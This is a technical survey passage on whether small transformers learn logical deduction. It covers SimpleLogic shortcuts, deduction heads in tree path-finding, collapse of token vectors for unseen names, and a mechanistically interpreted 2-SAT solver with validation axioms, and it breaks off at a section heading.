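Random guessing would score 50%. The correct procedure is the same for all three kinds of data, so a network that had learned it would do equally well on each. Training on both RP and LP did not help much, since a small change to the LP generator made the network fail again.

The two networks trained on only one source fail differently. The RP-trained network still scored 96.0% on LP at depth 3, so it may have learned something close to a derivation for the first few steps. The LP-trained network scored only 66.9% on RP at depth 1, where the proof takes a single rule.

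### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Zhang and colleagues trace the failure to a property of logic called the monotonicity of entailment. Adding a fact or a rule to a problem can make an unprovable query provable but never the reverse, so a query is more likely to be provable when there are more rules. In the RP data, the answer was yes for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of problems with 80, so a network can do better than chance just by counting rules. A yes is also more likely when there are more facts and less likely when rules have more premises.

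These correlations come from logic itself, so they appear in any dataset unless someone deliberately removes them. But their strength varies between generators, so a network that relies on them will fail when the generator changes.

To check whether BERT used the number of rules to predict the answer, the researchers generated ten times as many RP problems as they needed and discarded examples until, among problems with up to 80 rules, the count no longer predicted the answer. At depth 6, the original RP-trained network scored 88.3% on this balanced set, down from 95.5% on ordinary RP problems. A network trained on the balanced set scored 68.1% on LP at depth 6, compared with 57.3% for the original. Counting rules therefore explains part of the failure, but the network trained on balanced data clearly had not learned the correct procedure either.

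Removing several shortcuts at once quickly becomes impractical. The answer is yes for 90.8% of RP problems with 15 facts. The share rises to 97.5% when the problems also average about 2.7 propositions per rule, and to 99.1% when they have exactly 58 rules as well. Balancing this last group alone would require at least 55.6 times as much data.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning to reason from data is difficult in general. Their experiments cover a narrower case, in which BERT was trained on problems and their final answers, without the steps in between. *Reasoning in Transformers* (2024) extended SimpleLogic with the steps of a forward-chaining proof, so that a network could learn to choose the next rule. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues trained GPT-2 from scratch on multi-step mathematics and came to a view similar to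 Zhang's about networks that must answer without writing steps.

### Training against the shortcuts

*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* showed that better training can remove most of the failure, even when the network answers directly. Vompa and Tammet trained small transformers on RP problems up to depth 6 and tested them on LP and LP*. Their standard network has 8 layers, about 2.2 million parameters and no feed-forward layers.

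For every training problem, they constructed a near-copy with the opposite answer. To make an unprovable query provable, they added a rule that completed a proof and removed another rule with the same conclusion, so the number of rules stayed the same. To make a provable query unprovable, they usually had to remove several rules or facts, and they tried to replace each with one that didn't restore the proof. In the combined RP data, the correlation between the number of rules and the answer fell from 0.277 to 0.019. Some other correlations shrank by a smaller proportion. For example, the correlation between the number of rules that conclude the query and the answer fell from 0.486 to 0.131.

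A language model's usual attention mask prevents the tokens of a rule from attending to a fact that appears later in the problem. Vompa and Tammet removed this mask within the problem statement, so each token there can attend to the tokens before and after it, as in BERT. They also added a learned vector to each token to mark its logical role, such as fact, premise, conclusion or query.

The last change is to train the network to predict both a direct answer and a chain of thought, which writes out the forward chaining, in the same sequence after each problem. A mask keeps each from attending to the other, so the direct answer cannot copy from the written steps. But the same weights produce both, which pushes the network to use the same operations for both.

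They trained networks with every combination of the changes except the role markers, which every network had. For direct answers to LP problems up to depth 6, joint training with chain of thought raised accuracy by 18.9 percentage points on average and two-way attention raised it by 8.4. The paired examples added 7.1 points when the network also had joint training. Accuracy was 85.7% with all three changes and 56.8% with none of the three. The role markers' contribution is unknown. They reduce the parsing the network has to do, some of which the hand-built BERT does in its first layer, so these networks had an easier task than BERT did.

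Without joint training, the paired examples lowered accuracy on ordinary RP problems by 27.5 points on average. A network that had only the paired examples scored 55.7% on these problems, while the unmodified network scored 87.9%. Vompa and Tammet suggest that once the shortcuts are gone, a network trained only on direct answers has no usable signal to learn from. If so, much of the unmodified network's 87.9% came from shortcuts.

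### From 8 to 128 layers

Adding layers closed most of the remaining gap between direct answers and chain of thought. The table gives accuracy in percent on LP problems with up to 30 propositions. The training problems had a depth of at most 6.

| Layers | Direct, depth 0–6 | Chain of thought, depth 0–6 | Direct, depth 7–12 | Chain of thought, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
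| 16 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
| 32 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 98.3 |
| 96 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 77.8 | 96.0 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

Extra layers helped only under joint training. Without it, a 32-layer network scored 61.6% on LP up to depth 6, slightly worse than an 8-layer one. Adding attention heads to the 8-layer network raised its direct accuracy to at most 93.0%.

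The networks still do not extrapolate reliably to deeper problems. With 128 layers and up to 60 propositions, accuracy at depths 7 to 12 was 78.0% for direct answers and 83.0% with chain of thought. A 128-layer network that had learned forward chaining exactly should be able to carry out 12 steps.

The number of layers is also hard to explain. Zhang and colleagues' theorem implies that 8 layers are enough for depth 6, including parsing, but Vompa and Tammet needed 48 to keep direct answers on LP within one percentage point of chain of thought at every depth up to 6. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on questions with two to four steps. They found that the required number of layers grew only linearly with the number of steps, while the required training data grew exponentially.

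Sharing weights between layers also brings a trained network closer to the hand-built one. Vompa and Tammet trained a network that applies a single layer eight times. With a feed-forward part in that layer, it scored 95.9% on LP up to depth 6, compared with 89.1% for eight separate layers of the same kind. The network still took shortcuts, though. On RP problems of depth 6, it often reached its final answer in fewer than six passes, while on LP it took at least six.

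### Reading proved facts from every position

A network that forward-chains has to keep track of which propositions it has already proved. The hand-built BERT stores this in the truth value of each slot. Vompa and Tammet used a variant of the logit lens to look for a similar record in their trained networks.

An ordinary logit lens can fail at early layers because each layer may rotate the space of vectors, so the direction that means "provable" at the end points elsewhere in the middle. To undo this, they use a standard method called Procrustes alignment. For each layer they find the rotation or reflection R that minimises

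‖HR − H\*‖

where the rows of H are the vectors at that layer and the rows of H\* are the corresponding vectors at the target layer, here the last one. They then apply the network's own output weights for "provable" and "unprovable" to the aligned vectors. The method needs no labels. A rotation also leaves all lengths and angles unchanged, so it has much less freedom than a trained probe to compute the answer by itself.

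Vompa and Tammet applied this readout to every token of the problem statement and compared the results with a logic solver's. On problems up to depth 6, the readout's F1 score rose with the depth of the network. The readout works for other propositions throughout the problem, even though the direct answer only required this verdict for the query. This is consistent with a network that marks facts as proved wherever they occur. But they read these vectors without patching them, so it remains open whether later layers use the marks.

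Their readings at the query also suggest that the network does not always forward-chain. An alternative is to merge rules. Given the fact a and the rules "b if a", "c if b", "d if c" and "e if d", forward chaining needs four rounds to reach e. A network that merges neighbouring rules gets "c if a" and "e if c" in the first round and "e if a" in the second, after which the fact a proves e. This resembles the matrix squaring of Sakama and colleagues, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the depth. With several premises per rule, however, the number of merged rules can grow exponentially.

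When every rule had one premise, the 8-layer network's answer became readable after a number of layers equal to about log₂ of the problem's depth, as expected from merging rules. With three premises per rule, it became readable only when the number of layers matched the depth, as expected from forward chaining. Vompa and Tammet therefore warn that a network may learn more than one algorithm, and that this complicates causal tests. Neither algorithm fits all their results. Merging rules would skip the intermediate propositions that the readout detects, and forward chaining should not need 48 layers for six steps. They also mention the objection that sufficiently flexible maps can match any network to any algorithm.

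### Names the network has never seen

A derivation stays valid if every proposition gets a new name. SimpleLogic can't be used to test whether a model can handle new names, because all its problems take their names from the same 150 adjectives. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained 10-layer transformers to write out forward-chaining steps for similar problems, then replaced some or all of the names with tokens that had never appeared in training.

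The standard transformer failed even when only the query had a new name. Given the rule "if enchanting then X", where X is the new token, one network copied the rule into its chain of thought as "if enchanting then perfect". It then derived facts from the altered rule, never derived X and answered no. It had learned during training that tokens like X never occur in the output.

When all the names are new, a further problem arises in the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token. Lazić and colleagues proved that under plain gradient descent with weight decay, the distance between the vectors of two unseen tokens after a training step is at most

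(1 − ηλ + ηr²p)

times what it was before. Here η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay, r is the maximum length of the network's final vector, and p is the highest probability the network gives to either token. As the network learns that the unseen tokens never occur, p approaches zero. Once r²p is smaller than λ, the distance shrinks at every step. The training data contain nothing that could tell the two tokens apart, so their random initial difference fades and they end up with nearly the same vector.

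In these networks the same vectors also represent the input tokens, so the network receives almost identical inputs for several new names. The vectors collapsed in the experiments too, which used AdamW, a more complicated training method that the proof does not cover. They collapsed even with λ = 0, where the formula guarantees no shrinking, so weight decay cannot be the only cause.

Lazić and colleagues tried several remedies:

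- They added "copy attention", extra heads that send a token's input vector straight to the output. Together with a training vocabulary of 9,600 names, this solved the case of a single new name. With 600 or 2,400 names the ability appeared early in training and then disappeared. It did not help when every name was new.
- They froze all token vectors at their random starting values, which kept them distinct. All the networks could then handle new names, and those with copy attention did best.
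- They reset the token vectors every 100 steps, which also worked if the training names were varied enough or the network had copy attention. With copy attention and at least 600 names, it was enough to do this for the first 10,000 of 50,000 steps.

The results with frozen vectors show that a transformer can learn to apply rules independently of their names, and that much of the failure comes from how training updates the token vectors. But when Lazić and colleagues trained small language models on web text instead of logic puzzles, freezing the vectors made predictions considerably worse, while copy attention made them slightly better.

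The collapse also occurs in full-size language models. Google's Gemma 3 models have 99 unused tokens reserved for later applications. In the 1-billion-parameter version, the vectors of these tokens have an average cosine similarity of 0.78 (1 means they all point the same way), compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the 27-billion-parameter version, the figures are 0.24 and 0.01. When Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on logic problems, it reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps with adjectives or letters as names, but needed about 5,000 steps with the unused tokens.

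Building new names from familiar tokens, such as strings of letters, avoids the collapse but causes other errors. Networks trained on names of up to two or three tokens tended to cut longer names short. Those trained on names of up to four or five tokens did worse on longer names when the query began with the same letters as another proposition.

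## Small transformers that follow chains of rules

Vompa and Tammet could not determine which algorithm their networks had learned for rules with up to three premises. When every rule has a single premise, a derivation is a chain in which each rule's conclusion is the next rule's premise. Brinkmann and colleagues trained a small transformer on simple chains, followed its computation layer by layer, and tested much of their account by intervening in that computation.

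Their task is to find a path through a tree of 16 numbered nodes, each with at most two children. The prompt lists the 15 edges, each as a parent followed by its child, and then gives a goal and the root. The goal is always a leaf, a node without children. The network must output the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. An edge from 8 to 2 represents the logical rule "2 if 8", the root is the only fact, and the path is a derivation of the goal. No two rules share a conclusion, because no node has more than one parent. Phan and Yamamoto's hand-set layer needs the same condition to perform backward chaining correctly.

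The first step is often the hardest. If the root has two children, its own edges don't show which child leads to the goal, so the network has to work this out before it writes anything. Going from the goal back to the root never requires a choice, since each node has only one parent.

The network has 1.2 million parameters, vectors of 128 numbers, and six layers with one attention head each. After training on 150,000 trees with shuffled edge lists, it was 99.7% accurate on 15,000 new trees.

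### Climbing one level per layer

Maltoni and Ferrara (2026), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, repeated the experiment and give an example tree with these edges:

11→7, 8→2, 12→3, 11→15, 6→14, 4→8, 10→12, 15→6, 2→5, 4→13, 12→0, 6→1, 8→11, 5→9, 13→10

The goal is 9 and the root is 4, so the correct path is 4, 8, 2, 5, 9.

At the position of each child, the head in the first layer copies in the parent from the token before, so the position of 9 in "5→9" holds both 5 and 9. At the last position of the prompt, where the network makes its prediction, the head copies in the goal.

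The heads in the later layers then climb the tree from the last position. Each one finds the edge whose child is the most recently found node and copies that edge's parent. Brinkmann and colleagues call these deduction heads. Like an induction head, a deduction head finds an earlier copy of a token, but it returns what came before that copy instead of what came after.

| Layer | What the last position attends to | Node it adds |
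|---|---|---|
| 1 | the goal token | 9 |
| 2 | 5→9 | 5 |
| 3 | 2→5 | 2 |
| 4 | 8→2 | 8 |
| 5 | 4→8 | 4 |

The climb has reached the root, so the sixth head doesn't need to act as a deduction head. The network outputs 8, the node just below the root on this path. It then runs again with 8 added to the end of the input and outputs 2, repeating this process until it outputs 9.

This is close to the mechanism that Phan and Yamamoto set by hand, in which a goal matches the head of a clause and attention returns the body. But the trained network reads its rules from the prompt. It also adds each new node to the residual stream, so the path found so far remains in the vector, while the hand-set layer replaces the old goals.

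The researchers trained linear probes on 8,000 examples to check what the first layer does. They measured the probes by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect result. For reading the complete edge at the child's position, the score rose from 0.11 before the first layer to 1.00 after it. At the parent's position it rose only from 0.13 to 0.19, because the child comes later and the mask hides it. For reading the goal at the positions where the network predicts the path, the score rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

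The weights of the first two heads also fit this account. In the first layer, for example, the query and key match most strongly when a child's position attends to the parent's position just before it. In later layers, the feed-forward parts mix the outputs of earlier heads too much for this kind of analysis, so the evidence for the remaining deduction heads comes from interventions.

### Swapping outputs between trees

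The hypothesis is that the head in layer l writes the node l − 1 edges above the goal into the last position. In the example, the head in layer 3 writes node 2. Suppose that in a second tree the goal is 12 and the path up from it goes through 7 and then 2. The head in layer 3 should write node 2 there as well, although the rest of the tree is different. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the head's output on the first tree with its output on the second will hardly change the prediction.

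Brinkmann and colleagues made such swaps for every head and computed the causal scrubbing score, which is 1 if the loss stays the same after a swap and 0 if the network does no better than uniform guessing. The network has a vocabulary of 35 tokens, so uniform guessing has a loss of ln 35, or about 3.56. If the network's own loss were 0.01 and a swap raised it to 0.05, the score would be (0.05 − 3.56)/(0.01 − 3.56), or about 0.99. A confident wrong answer has a higher loss than a uniform guess, so the score can fall below 0.

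The scores were close to 1 for paths of up to five edges, the most that six layers can climb, since the first layer only fetches the goal. On longer paths, the hypothesis still explained most of what the heads in the first four layers did, but it failed for the last two layers. Swaps there made the network give wrong answers with high confidence, so the last two heads must be doing something other than climbing one more edge.

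### Partial paths in register tokens

One of the trees that Brinkmann and colleagues examined has the root 9, the goal 11, and these edges:

10→11, 12→10, 6→12, 3→2, 0→6, 4→3, 15→0, 14→4, 13→15, 8→14, 5→13, 7→8, 1→5, 9→7, 9→1

The correct path is 9, 1, 5, 13, 15, 0, 6, 12, 10, 11, which has nine edges. Climbing from 11, the last position would reach 10, 12, 6, 0 and 15 before the network ran out of layers, four edges short of the root. The network would not yet have the information needed to choose between 1 and 7 as the first step.

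The network gets further by climbing from several nodes at once. Some tokens in the prompt are no longer needed, such as a comma or a parent whose number the first layer has already copied to its child. The network uses the positions of these "register tokens" as working memory. In the first layer, each register copies a node of the tree, and in the following layers the same deduction heads climb from that node. The last position then collects the partial paths and joins those that overlap.

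Suppose one register starts from 6 and another from 13. After four layers, the last position holds 11, 10, 12 and 6, the first register holds 6, 0, 15 and 13, and the second holds 13, 5, 1 and 9. The fifth layer could copy in the first register's path, which would extend the last position's path up to 13. The sixth could copy in the second register's path, which reaches the root through 1, so the network would answer 1. This is only one way the paths could be joined, and Maltoni and Ferrara point out that the exact circuit is still unexplained.

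Each register's starting node depends mostly on the register's position. It can't depend on the goal, which comes later in the prompt. The register at position 36, for example, usually starts from node 6 whatever the tree looks like, but it starts from another node if 6 is a leaf or has not yet appeared in the list. Some of the partial paths inevitably lie on branches that don't lead to the goal.

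To test whether the registers hold partial paths, Brinkmann and colleagues used the attention weights to work out which nodes each register should contain. They could do this because almost all the attention weight was on one position. They then trained a linear probe to read these paths from the registers after layer 4, and it had an F1 score of 0.93.

For cases where the network had to choose between two children, they then replaced the contents of the registers after layer 4 with those from another tree and measured the change in the logits. The swap had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, hardly any at five, and a large effect beyond that. The network therefore uses the partial paths only when the climb from the goal is too short. But the network could still sometimes choose the right child on long paths after the swap, so something else must also contribute.

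### Looking one step ahead

The remaining contribution comes from a rule of thumb. When the goal is far away, a child that is a leaf can't be on the path, so the network favours children that have children of their own. Probes at the last position could not identify the current node's children at all after layer 4, but had an F1 score of 0.48 after layer 5 and 0.98 after layer 6. The scores for identifying whether those children are leaves were 0.50 after layer 5 and 0.96 after layer 6.

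The last two heads produce this preference by raising and lowering logits. They attend to all edges except those that start from the current node. Each edge they attend to lowers the logit of its child and raises the logit of its parent. The heads also lower the logits of nodes already on the path. A leaf is the child in one edge and the parent in none, so its logit goes down. Most other nodes are both a child and a parent, so the two effects roughly cancel. For a child of the current node, however, the heads skip the one edge that would have lowered its logit, so its logit goes up if it has children of its own.

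In the first example tree, node 11 has two children, 7 and 15. Node 7 is a leaf and node 15 has a child, so this mechanism favours 15. In the nine-edge example it doesn't help at the root, because nodes 1 and 7 each have a child. This rule of thumb works best on trees with very long paths, because a 16-node tree with such a path has few nodes left for side branches, so any side branches are short.

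The researchers repeated the causal scrubbing to account for this mechanism. They left intact whatever the last two heads read from the registers and the edges, and swapped only the rest. This time the network kept most of its performance at all path lengths. This confirms where the last two heads get their information on long paths, but it is weaker evidence of how they use it, because the experiment never swapped those contributions.

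The network in the tree task climbs edge by edge first and merges partial paths only near the end. In principle, it could have worked faster by merging them in every layer, as Vompa and Tammet's network seemed to do with one-premise rules. Each merge could double the length of the path, so four rounds of merging would have covered the longest possible path, which has 15 edges. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports an algorithm of this type in transformers trained to find connections in graphs, where each node's vector stores the set of nodes reachable from it.

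### A rerun with fewer conveniences

Brinkmann and colleagues name several limits of their analysis. They gave each node two different tokens, one for its appearances as a parent and one for its appearances as a child, so the network did not have to infer the role from the position. They also analysed only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root. The order especially affects the registers, since a register can only use edges that come before it. Preliminary checks suggested that for other orders the network uses similar mechanisms but different registers.

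Maltoni and Ferrara removed the first of these conveniences by using a single token for each node, and found that the network learned the task just as well. They also corrected two other problems. The published code scored the nodes of a path individually, although the paper reports accuracy on complete paths. The program that generated the trees built the correct path first and then attached the remaining nodes in numerical order, so any child whose parent was off the path had a higher number than its parent. An edge from a higher number to a lower one therefore had to start on the path, and a network could learn this pattern without following any edges.

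With corrected data and scoring, their network reached 99.9% and the original findings still held. It is unclear whether large language models use a similar mechanism, though *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) found that in five pretrained models, the heads that read facts tend to be in earlier layers than the heads that select premises.

### Two layers that write out the chain

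Maltoni and Ferrara also designed a task in which the network writes out a derivation step by step. A problem has five rules and a query, all made from the letters A to T, where "A>B" means "B if A". In their main example, the rules are C>D, A>B, B>C, E>F and D>E, and the query is A>F. The correct output lists the rules in order (A>B, B>C, C>D, D>E, E>F) and ends with a 1 for "yes". If the chain breaks, the network writes the rules up to the break, fills the remaining places with underscores, and ends with a 0.

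For this task they removed the feed-forward layers and kept only two layers with one attention head each, about 144,000 parameters in total. Training on 3,072 problems was enough for an accuracy of nearly 100% on new ones. They divide what the network does into three operations:

- **Rule completion.** After writing "A>", the network needs the conclusion of the rule. The first layer has copied A onto the ">" that follows it. It has also copied the premise of each rule in the prompt onto the conclusion, so the B in "A>B" carries a record of A. In the second layer, the ">" searches for A, finds this B and returns it.
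- **Rule chaining.** After "A>B,", the network needs a rule that starts with B. The first layer has copied B onto the comma. The second layer searches for B among the premises in the prompt, finds the one in "B>C" and returns B itself, which begins the next written rule. B was already at the comma, so the search presumably checks that such a rule exists. The B in "A>B" would be a false match, but premises always have the same places in the prompt, so the network can use position to exclude it.
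- **The final check.** The first layer copies the query's conclusion, F, to the last position. The second layer looks for F among the conclusions of the rules the network has written. If it finds F, the answer is 1.

The first two operations are both versions of the induction head. On 4,096 new problems, the second-layer head put an average of 99.2% of its attention on the expected position during rule completion and 99.8% during rule chaining.

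To see what information the heads were moving, the researchers also decoded the queries, keys and values. The unembedding matrix can't read a query directly, because the network has multiplied the residual stream by a learned matrix W to produce it. They therefore approximately reversed this multiplication. The singular value decomposition writes W as UΣVᵀ, where the diagonal matrix Σ records how strongly W passes on each direction in the residual stream. The researchers kept only the k strongest directions and multiplied the query by

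Wₖ⁺ = VₖΣₖ⁺Uₖᵀ

where Σₖ⁺ holds the reciprocals of the k largest values in Σ. This takes the query back to the residual stream without the information that W mostly discards, and the logit lens can then read it. The expected letter almost always ranked first. The method does need tuning, with about 50 of 128 directions for queries and values and about 110 for keys, and the researchers have no automatic way to choose these numbers.

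All this evidence is observational, since they did not patch or swap anything. It is still very consistent for rule completion and rule chaining. The final check is less certain, because they found it in attention links averaged over problems with the answer "yes", after lowering the threshold for showing a link from 0.4 to 0.1, and did not include it in their tests on the 4,096 new problems.

The small architecture was also harder to train. Only about 20% of runs converged within 250 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 80% for the full architecture with six layers, eight heads per layer and feed-forward layers. The researchers analysed only networks that had converged. In one run, the operations appeared one after another. At epoch 30, rule completion and chaining worked well only for the first rules of a chain. By epoch 50, the network wrote every chain correctly, but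 its final digit was right only 54.7% of the time. It learned the final check by about epoch 65.

### The same trees in the opposite order

The two-layer network has no registers, lookahead or stack of deduction heads. Maltoni and Ferrara trained the same small architecture on the tree task in both directions to find out how much of this difference comes from the written steps.

| Network | Order of the written path | Accuracy | Epochs |
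|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers with feed-forward layers | root to leaf | 99.9% | about 50 |
| 2 layers, attention only | root to leaf | 54% | 50 |
| 2 layers, attention only | leaf to root | 99.7% | 2 |

The two orders contain the same nodes but require very different computations. When the network writes the path from leaf to root, it finds each new node with one lookup from the node it has just written. The same head can do this at every step, so a longer path doesn't need more layers. If the network starts at the root instead, the first node may depend on the whole path. It then has to do all the lookups before it writes anything, which takes a new layer for each lookup or some way to run them in parallel.

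The order also affects what a reader can learn from the output. In the leaf-to-root version, the text is a fairly faithful record of the computation, because each written node is the result of one internal step. The six-layer network finds its path from the goal up but writes it from the root down, so a reader who took the written path for the network's method would get the direction wrong.

Writing the path still helps the six-layer network during training. After one epoch, the network was already much better at predicting the last nodes of a path, which are close to the goal and require only a short climb, than the first nodes. It also learned to solve problems with short paths before those with long ones. Maltoni and Ferrara therefore think the written path acts as a curriculum, in which the network learns easy cases and builds on them. This may also partly explain why joint training with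 a chain of thought improved the direct answers of Vompa and Tammet's networks.

Training failed when the networks had to answer without writing any steps. On the letter problems, even a six-layer network trained on 150,000 examples to answer only yes or no memorised the training set and did little better than chance on new problems. In the corresponding version of the tree task, the network had to say whether the leaf was still reachable after one edge was removed. Accuracy was 80–90% on the flawed trees but only 50–60% on the corrected ones.

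An early version of the letter problems at first seemed to be an exception. A small network learned to answer these problems correctly without writing any steps, but the researchers found no induction heads in it. Problems with the answer "no" always contained one extra letter, and the network had learned to count the letters.

### Separate buffers for intermediate results

A network that adds every intermediate result to the same vector must keep the results from interfering with each other. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Buffer Mechanism for Multi-Step Information Reasoning in Language Models*, studied this in a three-layer transformer trained on two-step chains. Each layer multiplies what it copies by its own matrix, so the same node is represented by a different vector depending on which layer wrote it. These matrices act as separate storage places, or buffers, and a later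 layer's query and key matrices can pick out the contents of one buffer with little interference from the rest. As in the tree task, the first layer joins pairs and each later layer takes one step, so L layers allow L − 1 steps. With a chain of thought, the model reuses the same buffers for each token it writes, and two layers are enough for a chain of any length. Based on this account, the researchers gave GPT-2 extra buffers by adding fixed random matrices to its attention weights, which reduced the training it needed on PrOntoQA, a set of logic questions in English, by 75%.

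### Proofs that training finds the path

In *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that gradient descent finds a mechanism of this sort for trees. Their single-layer transformer writes the path from the goal to the root. During training, the attention score between a node and its own copy in the edge list grows while the scores between different nodes stay small, so the softmax approaches hard attention. To write the path from root to goal, the network first writes it backwards and then reverses it. This takes two heads, one to find the next node and one to detect when the path has reached the root. The proof covers tree shapes absent from training, but all node names must come from the training vocabulary. It also assumes that token vectors are perpendicular and that each parent and child already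 share one vector in the input, so the network doesn't need the extra layer that joins them in the experiments.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, extended such proofs to directed graphs, where a node can have several parents and a path can reach a dead end or a cycle. In logical terms, several rules can share a conclusion, which Phan and Yamamoto's backward-chaining layer could not handle. The transformer writes out a depth-first search, following one branch until it fails, then going back to try another. Ma and Sojoudi proved that two layers can learn this by gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent, if the training examples treat all node names symmetrically. The first layer copies information from the preceding token, as in the tree task. A single layer could do the search only with far more capacity, which grows with the square of the number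 of nodes.

They also proved that a transformer with k layers, for k of at least 3, can look 1 + 2^(k−3) edges ahead when it chooses a branch. Six layers would be enough for nine edges, the length of the path from 9 to 11 in the long example. This result is about what the architecture can express. Their proof that training succeeds covers only the two-layer network.

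## A 2-SAT solver and how to check an interpretation of it

Maltoni and Ferrara's letter-counting network gave correct answers without deriving anything, which its accuracy alone would not have revealed. In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) studied another small transformer that answers logic problems without writing any steps. They worked out what it computes and proposed formal conditions that any account of a network's computation should meet. They published a revised version in 2025 as *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*.

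A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins two literals with "or". As in 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. The shorter clauses make the problem much easier, because each one is equivalent to two rules, each with a single premise. For example, the clause x₀ ∨ x₁ means both "if not x₀, then x₁" and "if not x₁, then x₀". A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when, for some variable, one chain of these rules leads from the variable being true to it being false and another chain leads back. Standard algorithms can check this in time proportional to the length of the formula.

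The researchers generated a million satisfiable and a million unsatisfiable formulas, each with ten clauses and up to five variables, and trained the network on 60% of them. The network has two layers, with one attention head in the first and four in the second, vectors of 128 numbers, and 512 neurons in each feed-forward layer. It reads a formula as a string that ends in a colon, then predicts "s" for satisfiable or "u" for unsatisfiable. After 1,000 epochs, it classified 99.76% of new formulas correctly. Since every formula has ten clauses, the network could not use the number of clauses as a shortcut, as BERT did with the number of rules in SimpleLogic.

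### Parsing clauses, then trying assignments

In the first layer, the head at the second literal of each clause attends mainly to that literal and the one before it. In the second layer, the heads at the final colon attend mainly to the ten second-literal positions. The first layer therefore appears to parse the formula into clauses, much as the tree network gathered each edge at its child node.

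Palumbo and colleagues trained decision trees to predict when each neuron in the second layer is active, because attention patterns did not explain what that layer does with the clauses. They found that 34 neurons evaluate the formula under particular truth assignments. The rest of the network acts as a logical "or", answering "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

A smaller formula with three variables illustrates the method:

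(x₀ ∨ x₁)(¬x₀ ∨ x₂)(¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂)

After the first layer, the positions of x₁, x₂ and ¬x₂ at the ends of the clauses hold the three clauses. A neuron could then test one assignment by computing max(0, 1 − v), where v is the number of clauses that the assignment violates. Attention can supply v, because the average number of violations per clause, multiplied by the number of clauses, gives the total. The trained neurons are less regular than this, and one neuron can respond to several assignments, but the idealised version gives:

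| x₀ | x₁ | x₂ | Violated clause | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ | 0 |
| true | true | false | ¬x₀ ∨ x₂ | 0 |
| true | false | true | none | 1 |
| true | false | false | ¬x₀ ∨ x₂ | 0 |
| false | true | true | ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ | 0 |
| false | true | false | none | 1 |
| false | false | true | x₀ ∨ x₁ | 0 |
| false | false | false | x₀ ∨ x₁ | 0 |

Two neurons are active, so the answer is "satisfiable". Adding the clauses ¬x₀ ∨ x₁ and x₀ ∨ ¬x₁ would rule out the two remaining assignments. All eight neurons would then be at 0, and the answer would be "unsatisfiable".

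An efficient algorithm would reach the same conclusion from two chains of implications. If x₀ is true, the new clause ¬x₀ ∨ x₁ makes x₁ true, which makes x₂ false, which makes x₀ false. If x₀ is false, x₁ must be true, and the other new clause then makes x₀ true.

The network's method doesn't scale, because each extra variable doubles the number of assignments, from 32 with five variables to more than a million with 20. The network learned a brute-force procedure although an efficient one exists, possibly because two layers can do little step-by-step work, such as following chains of implications, but can easily run 32 tests in parallel. Someone who knew only that the network was 99.76% accurate on a problem with efficient algorithms might have wrongly guessed that it had learned one.

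### Four axioms

Pan and colleagues could prove that their hand-compiled SAT solver goes through the same sequence of states as a version of DPLL, a standard search procedure. Palumbo and colleagues propose a statistical counterpart to such a proof for trained networks. They borrow from abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing a program by running a simplified version of it.

The researcher divides the network t into components that run one after another and writes an interpretation with the same number of steps, h₁, h₂ and so on. For the 2-SAT model, the first step turns the text into a list of clauses, the second turns the clauses into the states of the neurons, and the third applies the logical "or". The researcher also supplies an abstraction function αᵢ, which turns the network's vectors after component i into symbols, as a probe does, and a concretisation function γᵢ, which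 turns symbols back into vectors.

Let Tᵢ(x) be the network's vectors after i components on input x, and Hᵢ(x) the interpretation's symbols after i steps. Rᵢ is the remainder of the network, which takes the vectors after component i and produces the answer. With α₀ translating the input itself, the axioms require these equations to hold for each i:

| Axiom | Equation |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = Hᵢ(x) |
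| Component equivalence | αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))) |
| Prefix replaceability | t(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(Hᵢ(x))) |
| Component replaceability | t(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))))) |

Prefix equivalence compares the network's internal state with the result of running the interpretation from the start. At the second step of the 2-SAT model, this means parsing the text with an ordinary program, working out which neurons should be active, and checking whether they are. Component equivalence tests the second step alone, using the clauses that α₁ reads from the network's own vectors. The replaceability axioms require the final answer to stay the same when the interpretation's result is put into the network. Causal scrubbing also replaces vectors, but takes the new ones from other inputs instead of constructing them from symbols.

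Each equation must hold with probability at least 1 − ε for inputs from a chosen distribution. The researcher estimates ε by counting failures on test inputs and adding a confidence interval. Small errors in separate components can accumulate, so the axioms also cover prefixes. For example, if three components each fail component equivalence on at most 1% of inputs, running them in sequence can fail on up to 3%. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues' well-known analysis of a modular addition network gave evidence for the two component axioms but none for the prefix axioms.

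The division into components matters as much as ε. If the whole 2-SAT model counted as one component, the axioms would compare only final answers. An efficient chain-following solver would then pass with an error of about 0.24%, the network's own error rate, even though the network doesn't follow chains. The axioms therefore test an interpretation only down to the level of the chosen components, and any procedure that gives the same results within a component passes just as well.

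### Two readings of the same neurons

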